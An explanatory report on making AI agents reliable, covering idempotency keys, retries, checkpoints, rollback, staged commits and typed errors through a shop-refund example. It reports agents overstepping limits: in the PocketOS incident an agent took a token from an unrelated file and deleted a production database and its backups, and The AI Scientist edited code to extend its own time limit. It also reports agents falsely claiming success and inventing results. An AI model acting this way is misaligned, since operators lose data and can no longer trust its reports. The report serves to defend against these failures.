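3. The service looks for the key in its records and doesn't find it. It pays the refund and stores the key, the arguments and the reply.
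4. The network drops the reply, so the harness sends the same request again with the same key.
5. The service finds the key, skips the payment and returns the stored reply.

The service has to store the key and make the payment as a single unit, because a crash between the two would bring the original problem back. It also needs a rule for a repeat that arrives while the first request is still in progress. Li's simulated billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe. It returns the original charge if a key is repeated with the same arguments, and an error if the arguments differ.

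An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if the receiving service uses it to detect repeated requests. *UndoBench* (2026) tested two models on 12 workflows in which agents had to recover from faults. When agents sent keys but only some services used them to discard repeats, the agents recovered in 33% of the cases they could otherwise handle. When every service did so, they recovered in 97%, with no duplicates in 960 runs. The 21 remaining failures came from the models' own output and planning, which keys can't correct. If an agent requests a refund for the wrong item, for example, a key only keeps that refund from being issued twice.

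### What changes when a model writes the retry

In conventional software, the code that sends a request usually retries it with the same arguments. An agent's retry may instead come from a new model call, which can produce different wording. Two common methods of generating idempotency keys fail when this happens.

One way to create the idempotency key is to hash the request, which turns its text into a short code. Different texts almost always produce different codes, so rewording a retry can change the key. Suppose the refund tool has a field for the reason, and the model writes "lamp arrived broken" on the first attempt and "item damaged in delivery" on the second. The payment service then treats the second request as new and pays the refund again.

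The alternative is to let the model generate the key. *ACRFence* (2026), which is mainly about attacks, describes an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes. After the restart, the model generates a new reference number, so the bank accepts the repeat as a separate transfer. An accidental crash would have the same result.

Li's experiments suggest that current models usually handle idempotency keys well. In one variant, every action that wasn't already idempotent accepted a key, and agents attached one in 98% of runs with faults. Duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Li also examined retries made while the original request was still on its way. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of the 56 retries caused one. In two cases the model changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1", and both retries caused duplicates.

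Developers can make a hashed key more stable by leaving out the free text. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes that each tool specify which fields form its key. If the tool receives the same key again within 24 hours, it returns the stored result instead of repeating the action. This solves the wording problem but can block legitimate requests. Suppose the customer bought two $80 lamps, and the second one breaks the same afternoon the first is refunded. If the key contains only the order number and the amount, the tool returns the first refund's success message. The agent then tells the customer that her money is on its way, even though no second refund was issued.

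Adding the time to the key can make a retry look like a new request. If the key includes the current five-minute period, a request sent at 10:04:50 and repeated at 10:05:10 gets two different keys. For a retry after d seconds and periods of W seconds, the chance of this is d/W when d is smaller than W, so a retry after 20 seconds with five-minute periods gets a new key about 7% of the time. Longer periods reduce this risk but block more legitimate repeat requests.

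An idempotency key has to stay the same across every attempt at one intended operation and differ between separate operations. A call's arguments don't reliably show whether it is a retry, since the agent can word the same refund differently on a second attempt, and two separate refunds can have identical arguments. The harness therefore has to base the key on the intended operation and set it before the first attempt.

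Li recommends fixing one key per intended action and replacing any key the model supplies on a retry. In the shop, each returned item could have its own return number. When the model first requests a refund for return 61, the harness saves the key "refund-return-61" with the exact arguments and then sends the request. After a timeout, the harness resends the saved request without asking the model. If the model calls the refund tool for return 61 again, the harness substitutes the saved key and arguments. The second lamp has a different return number, so its refund goes through.

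This would also stop the email and chat agents from both refunding the same return, if they use the same return number. If each agent opened its own return for the lamp, the keys would differ, and the shop would still need a refund limit in its payment service. Some actions have no natural identifier. When an agent sends a customer two similar emails, the harness may not be able to distinguish a retry from a second message, so someone has to decide whether it is worse to send a duplicate or to drop a message the customer needed.

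### Checking before retrying

Many services don't accept idempotency keys, but an agent can still check whether an action took effect before retrying it. This requires a postcondition, a checkable statement about the world that is true if the action worked, such as "order 4417 has a refund of $80 for return 61".

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a wrapper, a layer of code around each tool, that combines such checks with keys:

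1. The wrapper carries out the action with a key.
2. If the tool clearly reports success or failure, the wrapper passes that on.
3. If the outcome is ambiguous, it waits briefly and checks the postcondition.
4. If the postcondition is true, it reports success without retrying. If it is false, the wrapper repeats the action with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper goes round the loop again until it reaches its limit.

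The postcondition has to describe the whole effect. A check that an invoice record exists would pass even if the amount were missing, so the wrapper also compares the invoice number and the amount.

The team injected four types of fault into a simulated environment. A request could time out after the server had started or finished the action, a completed change could stay invisible for a while, a tool could carry out only part of an action, or another process could change the data after the agent last read it. The agent used a small Gemini model at temperature zero. Its task was either to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message or to record an invoice. The team ran each task 25 times at each of three fault levels, with and without the wrapper.

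| Fault level | Duplicates when activating an account, without → with wrapper | Duplicates when recording an invoice, without → with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% → 0% | 32% → 0% |
| Medium | 44% → 16% | 52% → 16% |
| High | 72% → 20% | 76% → 20% |

At the high level, the wrapper also raised the success rate for activating accounts from 64% to 100%. With only 25 runs per setting, the reduction in duplicates was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons.

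The comparison overstates the wrapper's advantage, because the agent without it was told to retry immediately and not to check anything or use keys. Many current models check without being told to. The test also covered just two tasks, and the team wrote the postconditions by hand. Real services may offer no convenient way to check, and developers would have to write a new postcondition for every kind of action.

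In a separate test of account activation at the medium fault level, the team compared the wrapper with a version that checked but never retried. Immediate retries produced duplicates in about 42% of runs, the full wrapper in 28% and checking alone in 20%. Checking alone also had the highest success rate, at 80% compared with 72% for the full wrapper. For all three versions, the success and duplicate rates add up to 100%, so every failed run seems to have involved a duplicate. No run seems to have failed because an action never happened, probably because the timeouts struck after the server had received the request. Retries therefore had little to repair in this test, so the results don't show that they are useless.

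Some requests in Li's tests were never executed, so those actions would have remained undone without a retry. Agents that could retry completed the task in 99% of these runs and caused duplicates in 0.6%.

### Requests that are still on their way

Even a perfect postcondition can give the wrong result if the harness checks it too early. If the lamp refund is still queued at the payment service, the harness finds no refund and sends another request, and the service then carries out both requests.

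Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. Suppose a policy always completes the job within T seconds, even when the network loses the original request. It must then resend a lost request within that time. Now suppose the original request is only slow and takes effect after δ seconds, where δ > T. Every check in the first T seconds gives the same result as if the request were lost, so the policy resends it and the action happens twice.

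If a service guarantees that no request takes longer than a fixed time, the harness can wait that long, plus any delay before changes become visible, and then check whether the action took effect. Few services publish such a limit.

The experiments covered 25,930 runs by nine models. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked first and caused duplicates in just 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, the same models caused duplicates in 56% of runs. Some agents waited, but they timed the wait from the error message, and the request took effect after the wait ended. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying produced a duplicate.

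Li compared waiting with using idempotency keys for four of the models. Delayed requests took effect after 90 seconds in one test and after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours in another. Success means that every required action happened exactly once, and the times are in simulated minutes.

| Method | Success, 90-second delay | Success, variable delay | Time per run, variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
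| Agent's own judgment | 39% | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Every action accepts a key | 91% | 92% | 0.9 min |
| The same, with software that attaches the keys | 93% | 94% | 1.5 min |

Waiting works better than idempotency keys when the delay is short and known, because agents sometimes leave the key off the first attempt. Keys are far better when the delay is unpredictable. The exact figures for unpredictable delays depend on the distribution Li chose.

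Sometimes the network delivers one request twice and reports success, so the agent sees no error that would prompt it to check. The strongest models caused duplicates in 74% of these runs. In the experiment with four models, making every action accept an idempotency key reduced this rate to 7%.

A check that can miss recent changes may be worse than none. Among the strongest models, agents duplicated actions in 13% of runs when they had no way to check them, compared with 28% to 31% when they did. Agents that couldn't check usually passed the case to a human. Li also found that one model passed fewer cases to a human after it was told that the software around its tools would verify retries, and its duplicate rate for delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

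Agents seldom report these mistakes. In 90% of the runs with duplicates, the agent reported at the end that the task was completed. Li used simulated services, but agents in other tests also made many false reports of success.

### Checkpoints and durable execution

The harness can also crash. A checkpoint is a saved state from which an interrupted run can continue. Durable execution saves the result of each step of a program in a database, so that after a crash the software can read back the completed results and continue from the first unfinished step. DBOS, which sells durable execution software, recommends saving every model call and tool call in *AI Agents Do Weird Things (and what to do about it)*.

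Besides saving time, storing the model's request keeps its wording from changing on a retry. If the harness has stored a request for an $80 refund, it can reuse that request after a crash instead of asking the model again.

Even if the harness saves each step, it can crash between an action and its log entry. If it records the refund as done and crashes before sending it, the restarted run skips the refund. If it sends the refund first and crashes before recording it, the restarted run pays again. Both failures are possible because the payment service and the harness's database can't save their changes in a single transaction.

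The usual solution is to record the intention and the key before sending the request, and to record the result afterward. If there is an intention without a result after a crash, it is unclear whether the request took effect. The harness can resend the request with the same key, or ask the payment service what happened to it, which engineers call reconciliation. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that blocks automatic repeats until reconciliation has supplied enough evidence.

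In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested how much each part of the system contributes. Xu crashed an agent's harness at chosen moments and compared its log with a separate record of what the target database had done. In 200 crashes and replays, the full system repeated no actions, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117.

Xu then removed one part at a time. Without the log of intentions and results, the system still repeated no actions, apparently because the target recognised the keys. But the harness had no final record of any of the 170 actions that took effect, and it recovered in 200 of 300 trials instead of all 300. With the log but no reconciliation, the system again repeated no actions, but all 100 crashes between an effect and its log entry remained unresolved, so a shop in that position couldn't tell the customer whether it had paid her.

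The full system processed about a seventh as many actions per second as the least protected version. The slowdown would probably matter less in a working agent, which spends much of its time waiting for the model. Xu used stored model outputs to keep the trials comparable, so the study didn't test reworded retries. The system might have treated them as new actions, because its keys include a hash of the arguments.

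Many deployed agents lack even basic checkpoints. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems that run in containers and use LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. A container is a packaged program that a platform such as Docker can stop and replace at any time. LangGraph can save conversations and paused runs only if the developer gives it permanent storage.

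Of the 265 systems that needed to keep information between requests, 37.4% would lose it when the program restarted and 41.5% when the platform replaced the container, as happens in a routine update. Most of the systems that failed on a restart had no permanent storage, and some had a database but kept the agent's state in memory. Among systems that pause for human approval, 41% would lose the paused run, such as a refund waiting for a clerk's signature.

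These figures come from reading code, but the team also ran 12 of the systems and triggered restarts, crashes and updates. Fourteen of the 16 predicted failures occurred. The sample contains only public LangGraph projects with at least ten GitHub stars, and companies may take more care with their private systems.

Saving an agent's state doesn't guarantee that an interrupted run will resume, or that it will resume safely. Of 61 systems that ran agents in the background, 54 had no mechanism for continuing an interrupted run. When LangGraph's production server resumed one, it repeated the interrupted step, including the model call. If that step also sends a refund, the model may word its output differently the second time. An idempotency key hashed from that wording may then not match the first key, and the refund could be sent twice. Mastouri and colleagues found five projects whose developers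 had fixed repeated actions with an idempotency key or a similar safeguard.

### What the Model Context Protocol guarantees

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing and calling tools. A server, the program that provides the tools, can use the "idempotentHint" field to indicate that a client can safely call a tool again with the same arguments (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

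The label is only a hint that the protocol does not check, and clients must not rely on it unless they trust the server. If a server leaves it out, clients should assume the tool is not idempotent. This default is cautious, but according to the project, many servers provide no labels and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

Even an accurate label covers only calls with the same arguments, so it doesn't guarantee that a retry is safe if the model has reworded it. The label also describes the tool in general, so the server can't use it to recognise a particular request. The server would need a key for that, and the protocol has no standard field for one. In March 2026 the developer MarlzRana (2026) drafted code to add the field, but another contributor replied that the software couldn't include a field missing from the specification, and that the project had left keys to a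 future proposal.

The July 2026 revision doesn't add a key either. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) states that if the connection breaks during a response, the client must send the request again under a new request ID. The server therefore can't use that ID to spot the repeat. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) states that the server must treat the broken connection as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical. The refund may already have gone out by then.

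Li argues that the protocol should have a standard idempotency key, a way to check the outcome of each action, and published limits on delays. For now, a tool's developer can add a key as an ordinary argument, but the harness has to be told which argument it is.

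## Rollback: undoing what an agent has done

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state after a failed or unwanted action. An idempotency key stops an agent from paying the same refund twice, but a refund that should never have been paid has to be undone. In the earlier example of the customer with two orders, the agent refunded the wrong one, a kettle that worked. Suppose the kettle cost $45 and the shop notices the mistake an hour later. By then the agent has set the order's status to "refunded", sent the money and emailed the customer. The shop can fully roll back only the order's status.

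### What the shop can and can't restore

An agent's mistake can leave traces in its context and memory, a half-finished job on systems its operator controls, and effects in the outside world.

| What the agent changed | What the shop can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Its prompt and saved notes | Restore an earlier copy | Later notes based on the wrong ones |
| The order's status in the database | Write back the old value | Reports that already used the wrong value |
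| The payment | Charge the customer $45 again | Two entries on her statement, fees, or a declined card |
| The email | Send a correction | Whatever she did after reading the first one |

The new charge is a compensation, an action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. No action can offset the email, because the customer has already read it.

Little research covers rolling back an agent's own memory, although it looks like the easiest thing to restore. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. It found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering it, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". Rollback is difficult partly because agents derive new memories from old ones. If an agent saves the note "customer reported a broken kettle" and a later run condenses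 several notes into "customer often reports broken goods", deleting the first note leaves the second in place.

### Snapshots

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that takes snapshots of an agent's sandbox between tool calls. The software saves running programs as well as files, because a program that loaded its settings at startup will keep using them even after someone restores the settings file.

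Copying everything after each tool call would be slow, so Planarian saves only what has changed. When a program edits a file, the file system keeps the old blocks of data and writes the new ones elsewhere, so a snapshot of the files is little more than a list of blocks. Planarian treats the memory of running programs in a similar way, and it can do much of this work while the harness waits for the model. In replays of recorded runs, the snapshots added 1% to the time for nine system-administration tasks, compared with 20% for full copies. For 16 software-configuration tasks, the snapshots added less than 3%, compared with 59% for full copies.

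The agent can also use snapshots to try again. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to an earlier point scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't, although in two other games the gain was only 40%. Games are a favourable case because everything that matters is inside the sandbox, whereas a snapshot of a shop's computer doesn't include the payment company's records.

### Keeping the context and the world in step

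Guo and colleagues point out that after a rollback, the agent's prompt may describe effects that no longer exist. Suppose the shop restores the kettle order to "delivered" but doesn't change the agent's history. The history still shows that the order was successfully changed to "refunded", so the agent may tell the customer that the refund stands.

The opposite mismatch is just as harmful. If the harness returns the prompt to a point before the refund but the money has already gone out, the agent may pay again, as it may after a crash. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that, to avoid this, the system has to record which effects it has released.

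In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of restoring only part of the state. They gave 82 long engineering tasks to GPT-5.4, and after each submission a checker reported the first requirement the work failed to meet. A stuck agent could choose an earlier checkpoint. The system then restored the files and the prompt from that checkpoint and added the agent's summary of what it had learned from the failed attempt.

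| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Never goes back | 62.2% |
| Restores files and prompt, adds summary | 87.8% |
| Restores files only, adds summary | 65.9% |
| Restores prompt only, adds summary | 43.9% |
| Restores files and prompt, no summary | 51.2% |

Restoring the prompt but not the files was worse than never going back, presumably because the agent then worked among changes it had no record of making. Going back without a summary was also worse, since the agent could repeat the same mistake.

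The full version helped in one task, where an agent using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue a set of images without changing six deliberately malformed test files. It ran the cataloguing program in the wrong mode, which overwrote all six with valid images. An agent that carried on from there made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals. Another restarted the whole task 26 times, which brought back the files but lost the finished repairs each time. The agent that could rewind went back to just before the cataloguing, kept the repairs and completed the task.

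These results depend on the checker, which alerted the agent that something was wrong. The system restores only the files in the agent's workspace, so it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services.

Designers disagree about whether to keep the history of the failed attempt. Planarian leaves it in the prompt and adds a notice of the rollback, so that the agent keeps the evidence and the harness can manage its prompt as usual. AgentRewind removes the history and keeps only the summary. The gap between 65.9% and 87.8% favours removal, at least for that model and those tasks. *Belayer* (2026), a recovery system for training agents, likewise restores files, running programs and the model's context to the same point in the run.

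### Transactions

Databases offer a stronger kind of undo. A transaction is a group of changes that a database treats as one unit. Suppose that marking an order as refunded also means adding a line to the shop's ledger. A transaction would give the shop four guarantees, known by the initials ACID:

- Atomicity: the database makes both changes or neither.
- Consistency: the finished transaction obeys the database's rules, for example that no refund exceeds the price.
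- Isolation: transactions that run at the same time have the same result as if they had run one after another.
- Durability: once the transaction commits, meaning that it becomes final, its changes survive a crash.

Undoing a database transaction before it commits is simple, because the database just discards the changes. But its guarantees don't cover actions outside the database, such as making a payment or sending an email. Protocols exist for committing across several systems at once, but *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) notes that they need more coordination and can leave participants blocked while the outcome is uncertain. An agent's job may also last for hours, and locking an order record for that long would hold up everyone else who needed it.

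*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) keeps the four ACID terms but loosens their meanings to suit agents. Atomicity means that effects appear only after the required steps and checks succeed, and that the system otherwise reverses or compensates for whatever it can. Consistency means that the outcome meets the task's conditions and fits the evidence, even if the steps vary between runs.

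One data-analysis agent works in cycles. It explores the data without changing anything, runs its analysis code and then validates the result. If validation fails, it tries again, up to twice, and keeps the failed attempt out of the workspace and its memory. As part of validation, a small language model estimates how much the evidence from the exploration raises the probability of the agent's code. If the increase is very small, the agent probably ignored what it found.

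The agent scored 90.0 on one of the six subject areas in a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, but only 78.3 when failed attempts stayed in its workspace and memory. This fits the AgentRewind results, though scores on individual tasks typically varied by almost 19 points between runs. The study tested only data analysis, where a failed step leaves bad files but sends nothing to anyone. The agent's consistency check is also weaker than a database's, which can determine exactly whether a refund exceeds the price. The agent only estimates whether an answer is right, so it may accept a wrong one.

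### Sagas and compensating actions

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for jobs too long for a single transaction. A saga divides the job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which commits separately, and pairs every step with a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step j fails, the system compensates for the earlier steps in reverse order, so the whole sequence is

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

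Chang and Geng give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a train for a trip to Germany. If the train booking fails, the agent cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller is then roughly where she started, except for any cancellation fees.

The saga gives up isolation to get this flexibility. Other people can see its intermediate results and act on them, so somebody may book a worse hotel because the saga is holding a room that it will later release. A cancellation can also time out, so compensating actions need to be idempotent.

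Chang and Geng's system SagaLLM applies this pattern to teams of agents. It logs what each step did and why, along with the details needed to cancel it, such as booking numbers and deadlines. It also keeps a graph of which steps depend on which, so a cancelled flight affects the hotel booked for the same dates but not an unrelated purchase. Separate agents with short prompts check the plan, because a model in a long conversation may lose track of its constraints.

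The tests were planning puzzles, such as getting a family to Thanksgiving dinner after a delayed flight. No agent booked or cancelled anything, so the results provide no evidence about compensation. In one puzzle, a driver had reached an airport at 12:40, and a traffic alert arrived at 1:00. DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025, produced a new plan in which the driver set off for the airport after the alert. A model that omits completed steps when it replans can't be trusted to work out which ones need compensation, so the harness should keep the log.

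Somebody also has to write the compensating actions, though software can generate them for databases. Guo and colleagues place a program between the agent and the database that turns each change into a small transaction. The program saves the rows that are about to change, makes the change and records which rows it affected. To undo the change, it puts the saved rows back and deletes any new ones. It refuses to run any request it can't make reversible. Their prototype works only for databases and assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If a clerk corrected the kettle order after the agent's edit, restoring the saved row would erase the clerk's correction too.

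### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental firms. The details come from a social media post by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, as reported in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*.

The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine task when it found that two credentials didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) on Railway, which hosted the company's systems. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also be used to delete volumes.

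The agent deleted the volume with a single request. Railway asked for no confirmation and did not limit the token to the test environment. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. It also destroyed the backups, because Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he wrote that the company still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. He later confirmed that the data was recovered, so a copy must have survived somewhere the token didn't give access to.

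When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. Whether or not that was the real reason, the broad token, the missing confirmation and the location of the backups all mattered.

Other reports describe similar incidents, including the deletion by Replit's assistant in July 2025. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, though the story seems to rest on the user's account. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped the show's finished season. These reports don't show how often agents delete things, because people don't report the days when nothing is deleted.

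### When rollback works

Engineers can fully undo an agent's action if they have a restore point the agent can't reach, a later action can reverse the effect, and someone notices the mistake before others act on the result.

PocketOS had backups, but the agent's token could delete them. A backup protects against an agent only if deleting it requires different credentials, preferably ones that don't appear in any file the agent can read. The backup also has to be recent. If the lamp shop restores last night's copy of its database, it undoes the agent's mistake but also loses this morning's orders, which somebody has to re-enter from emails and payment records.

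Whether an action can be undone depends more on the service than on the type of action. Deleting a file is reversible if the system moves it to a bin for 30 days and irreversible if it wipes the disk. A payment may be easy to cancel until the bank processes it. Developers therefore have to find out how each tool behaves, and a mistake can do serious damage. The PocketOS agent sent an ordinary request to an ordinary interface, and the warning about backups was in the platform's documentation.

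The time limit matters most for mistakes that nobody notices right away. Crane noticed the deletion almost at once, so the outcome depended on whether a copy existed. After a wrong refund, the old order status is easy to restore, but the mistake may go unnoticed for weeks. By then the shop may have filed its monthly accounts using the wrong status, and restoring the order status won't correct the accounts. The shop can't rely on agents to alert it to a mistake, because they often report success on tasks they have failed.

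### Delaying the commit

If an action fails one of these conditions, the alternative is to hold it back until the shop is ready to make it final. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that does this for a whole job. It works as follows:

1. Cordon intercepts each tool call before it takes effect.
2. If the call changes files, Cordon makes the change in a shadow copy. The agent's later steps see the changed files, but nobody else does.
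3. If the call would send something outside, Cordon puts it in an outbox with its destination, its contents and an idempotency key.
4. At the end of the job, Cordon checks the file changes and the waiting messages together against its rules and the agent's permissions.
5. If the job passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the messages. If not, it discards both.

Checking the job as a whole can catch problems that don't show up in any single call. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command in a folder where it was allowed to work. The command looked harmless, but in the shadow copy it deleted more files than the rules allowed, so Cordon discarded the deletions.

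Chen and colleagues tested rollback with five scripted failures over 15 trials. Cordon discarded the unwanted changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and work could continue in all 15 cases. Two standard commands in Git, the usual version-control tool for code, left a median of 73 differences in the files and passed none of the checks. A more thorough combination of Git commands passed 12 but failed where the agent had changed a file's permissions.

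The test left out the hardest parts of rollback for an agent. It used no model, so it didn't show whether an agent could notice the failure or decide how far to go back. Success was measured by comparing files and continuing the scripted work, so the test didn't cover reversing a payment or any other effect outside the machine. The rollback is fast partly because Cordon prepares for it in advance. In separate tests with a model, Cordon's own work took 22% to 23% of the running time, not counting waits for approval.

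*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles an agent's actions according to whether they can be undone. It immediately carries out reversible actions, such as booking a hotel with free cancellation, and compensates for them if the job fails. It holds local changes that can wait and applies them at the end. It also holds irreversible actions, such as emails and bank transfers, and tells the agent that they are queued.

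Atomix also waits for all earlier jobs that affect the same record to finish. If another job changes the record in the meantime, Atomix cancels the waiting one. This could prevent the double refund by the email and chat agents if Atomix held both payments, because the chat agent's refund would be based on an order record that the email agent had since changed. In a simulation with four agents making conflicting changes to the same order, Atomix allowed no conflicts in 100 runs, compared with almost five per run when the software locked the record only during each call.

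In another test, the team ran jobs that included sending an email and made the jobs fail, for example through a timeout or a broken tool. The table shows how many emails went out even though the job failed.

| Method | Emails sent in 500 failed jobs |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensating actions | 400 |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with emails wrongly labelled | 300 |

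Every method delivered all the emails it should have. Two older techniques that also hold messages back matched Atomix's zero, so the benefit comes from the delay rather than anything unique to Atomix. The last row shows how much depends on how the developer labels the tools. PocketOS might have had the same problem, since a developer could easily have labelled "delete volume" as reversible, assuming the backups would survive.

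Delaying actions also causes problems. An agent can't use the result of an action that hasn't happened, such as the reference number of a payment, and if it reports "I have emailed the customer", that isn't yet true. When several irreversible actions are waiting, the system has to release them one at a time, so one may succeed before the next fails. Mohammadi and colleagues note that software outside the services can't prevent this, so Atomix records which actions went out and which didn't. The shop should therefore release the payment before the email, because a missing email is easier to fix than one promising a payment that failed.

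Holding an action also helps only if something checks it before it is released. Atomix leaves developers to supply any check of whether an action makes sense. The kettle refund would pass, because every step succeeded and no other job interfered. To stop it, the shop would need a rule that compares the item with the customer's complaint, or a person who must approve the refund.

Approval works best when the person sees the consequences as well as the request. People can easily approve "Delete volume?" by reflex, but not "Delete the production database and all its backups?" A staging system can show the second prompt because it has already computed the effects. Cordon also ties each approval to one action, one destination and a limited time, so a clerk who approves a $45 refund hasn't approved the next one.

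When actions are too frequent to approve individually, the shop can delay them instead. If it catches 60% of wrong refunds within an hour and 90% within a day, holding every refund for a day rather than an hour would stop more of the wrong ones before any money moves, but every customer with a genuine claim would also wait a day.

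## Explicit failure modes: stopping, refusing and asking for help

Before a clerk can approve a refund, the harness has to pause the run and record why it paused. The basic agent loop can't do this. It also ends a run the same way whether the agent paid the refund or gave up.

An explicit failure mode is a named state, other than success, that a run can stop or pause in and that the rest of the system can recognise. If the lamp agent's run ends as "outcome unknown", the shop's software can look up the payment before anyone writes to the customer. The software can't act on a closing message such as "There may have been an issue with your refund".

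An exception is narrower because it concerns a single operation, and the run may still recover and finish normally. A silent fallback replaces the failed operation with something worse without reporting it. For example, the order lookup times out and the harness supplies yesterday's copy of the order as if it were current. Graceful degradation also reduces the service, but users are informed. For example, the agent keeps answering questions about deliveries while refunds are down and tells customers that refunds are unavailable.

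### End states for a refund

The lamp agent could use six end states:

| End state | When it applies | What the shop's system does next |
|---|---|---|
| Done and verified | The payment records show an $80 refund for return 61 | Emails the customer and closes the case |
| Definitely failed | The payment service rejected the request and no money moved | Starts a new run or offers store credit |
| Outcome unknown | The request timed out and a check settled nothing | Blocks other refunds for return 61 and keeps checking |
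| Not permitted | The refund exceeds the agent's limit | Sends the case to someone with more authority and doesn't retry |
| Budget exhausted | The run reached its limit on steps, time or money | Saves a checkpoint and lists the actions that took effect |
| Needs a person | The customer has two orders and hasn't said which one she means | Saves the run and puts the question in a queue with a deadline |

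Treating an unknown outcome as a definite failure can lead to paying a customer twice, because a run that timed out may already have made the payment. If a run times out and then exhausts its budget, the harness should record both the exhausted budget and the unknown outcome, because anyone considering a new payment needs to know that the first may have gone through.

The harness should assign most of these states from the payment records, because agents often claim success on tasks they have failed. The model can ask for human help, but it shouldn't be able to mark a refund as verified. The deadline also matters, because without it a paused run that no clerk opens becomes another silent failure.

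### Typed tool errors

The harness can distinguish these states only if the tools return enough information. A typed error is a machine-readable reply that names the kind of failure. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, use four kinds:

- A transient error, such as a dropped connection, should clear by itself, so the agent can repeat the call.
- A fixable error names something to change, such as a missing order number.
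- An unrecoverable error, such as a denied permission, means that the agent should stop and tell the user.
- An ambiguous error, such as a missing file, has no single correct response.

Models often respond badly to plain error messages. After a transient error, five of six open-weight models retried the call at most 37% of the time. The team therefore added a sentence of advice for each kind of error except the ambiguous one, and found that where the advice appeared in the conversation could matter as much as what it said. Llama 3.3 70B normally stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors. When the software deleted the failed call and put the error and advice in the user's earlier message, the model stopped only 2% of the time. When the software kept the failed call and added the same text as a new user message, the model always stopped.

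On ToolMaze, a benchmark with broken tools, automatic advice raised the success rate after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. The software that gave the advice had to infer the error type from the error's wording, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of errors. A version that was given every error's type raised the success rate by another 17 to 19 points, which suggests that tools should report the error type. The advice made no measurable difference on a second benchmark.

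Woo and colleagues also gave a coding agent tasks that needed data from a service that refused access. Without advice, the agent wrote a file of invented results in a third of its runs with one model and half with another. With advice, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing, though this test had only six tasks.

Woo and colleagues didn't test tools with side effects, such as payments, and they warn against advising a retry unless repeating the call is known to be harmless. A payment tool's error message should therefore also state whether the money moved (yes, no or unknown) and whether the harness can reuse the idempotency key. Many tools give much less information. Woo and colleagues cite an audit of tool servers in which standard fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberate failures but never gave a cause or a remedy.

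Models can misuse correct information when they have to interpret it. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid idempotency key and a useless one after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the useless one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. A harness that attaches the key itself avoids the problem.

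### Budgets and circuit breakers

A series of retries can go on indefinitely even if each one is reasonable. A budget caps the steps, time or money a run can use. The lamp refund needs four model calls, so a limit of 12 would leave room for a few problems and still stop an agent that is stuck in a loop.

Retries also multiply when several layers retry the same request. If the network library, the harness and the model each try three times, the payment service may receive 27 requests for one refund. The Amazon Web Services guide *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* recommends a separate retry budget and waits that grow after each attempt. The waits should also vary randomly, so that clients that failed at the same time don't all retry at once.

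Budgets belong in the harness, where the agent can't change them. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran over their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

A hard limit can also stop a run at a bad moment, such as after the agent issues a refund but before it records the refund. Before an irreversible action, the harness should check that enough of the budget remains to carry out the action and verify the result.

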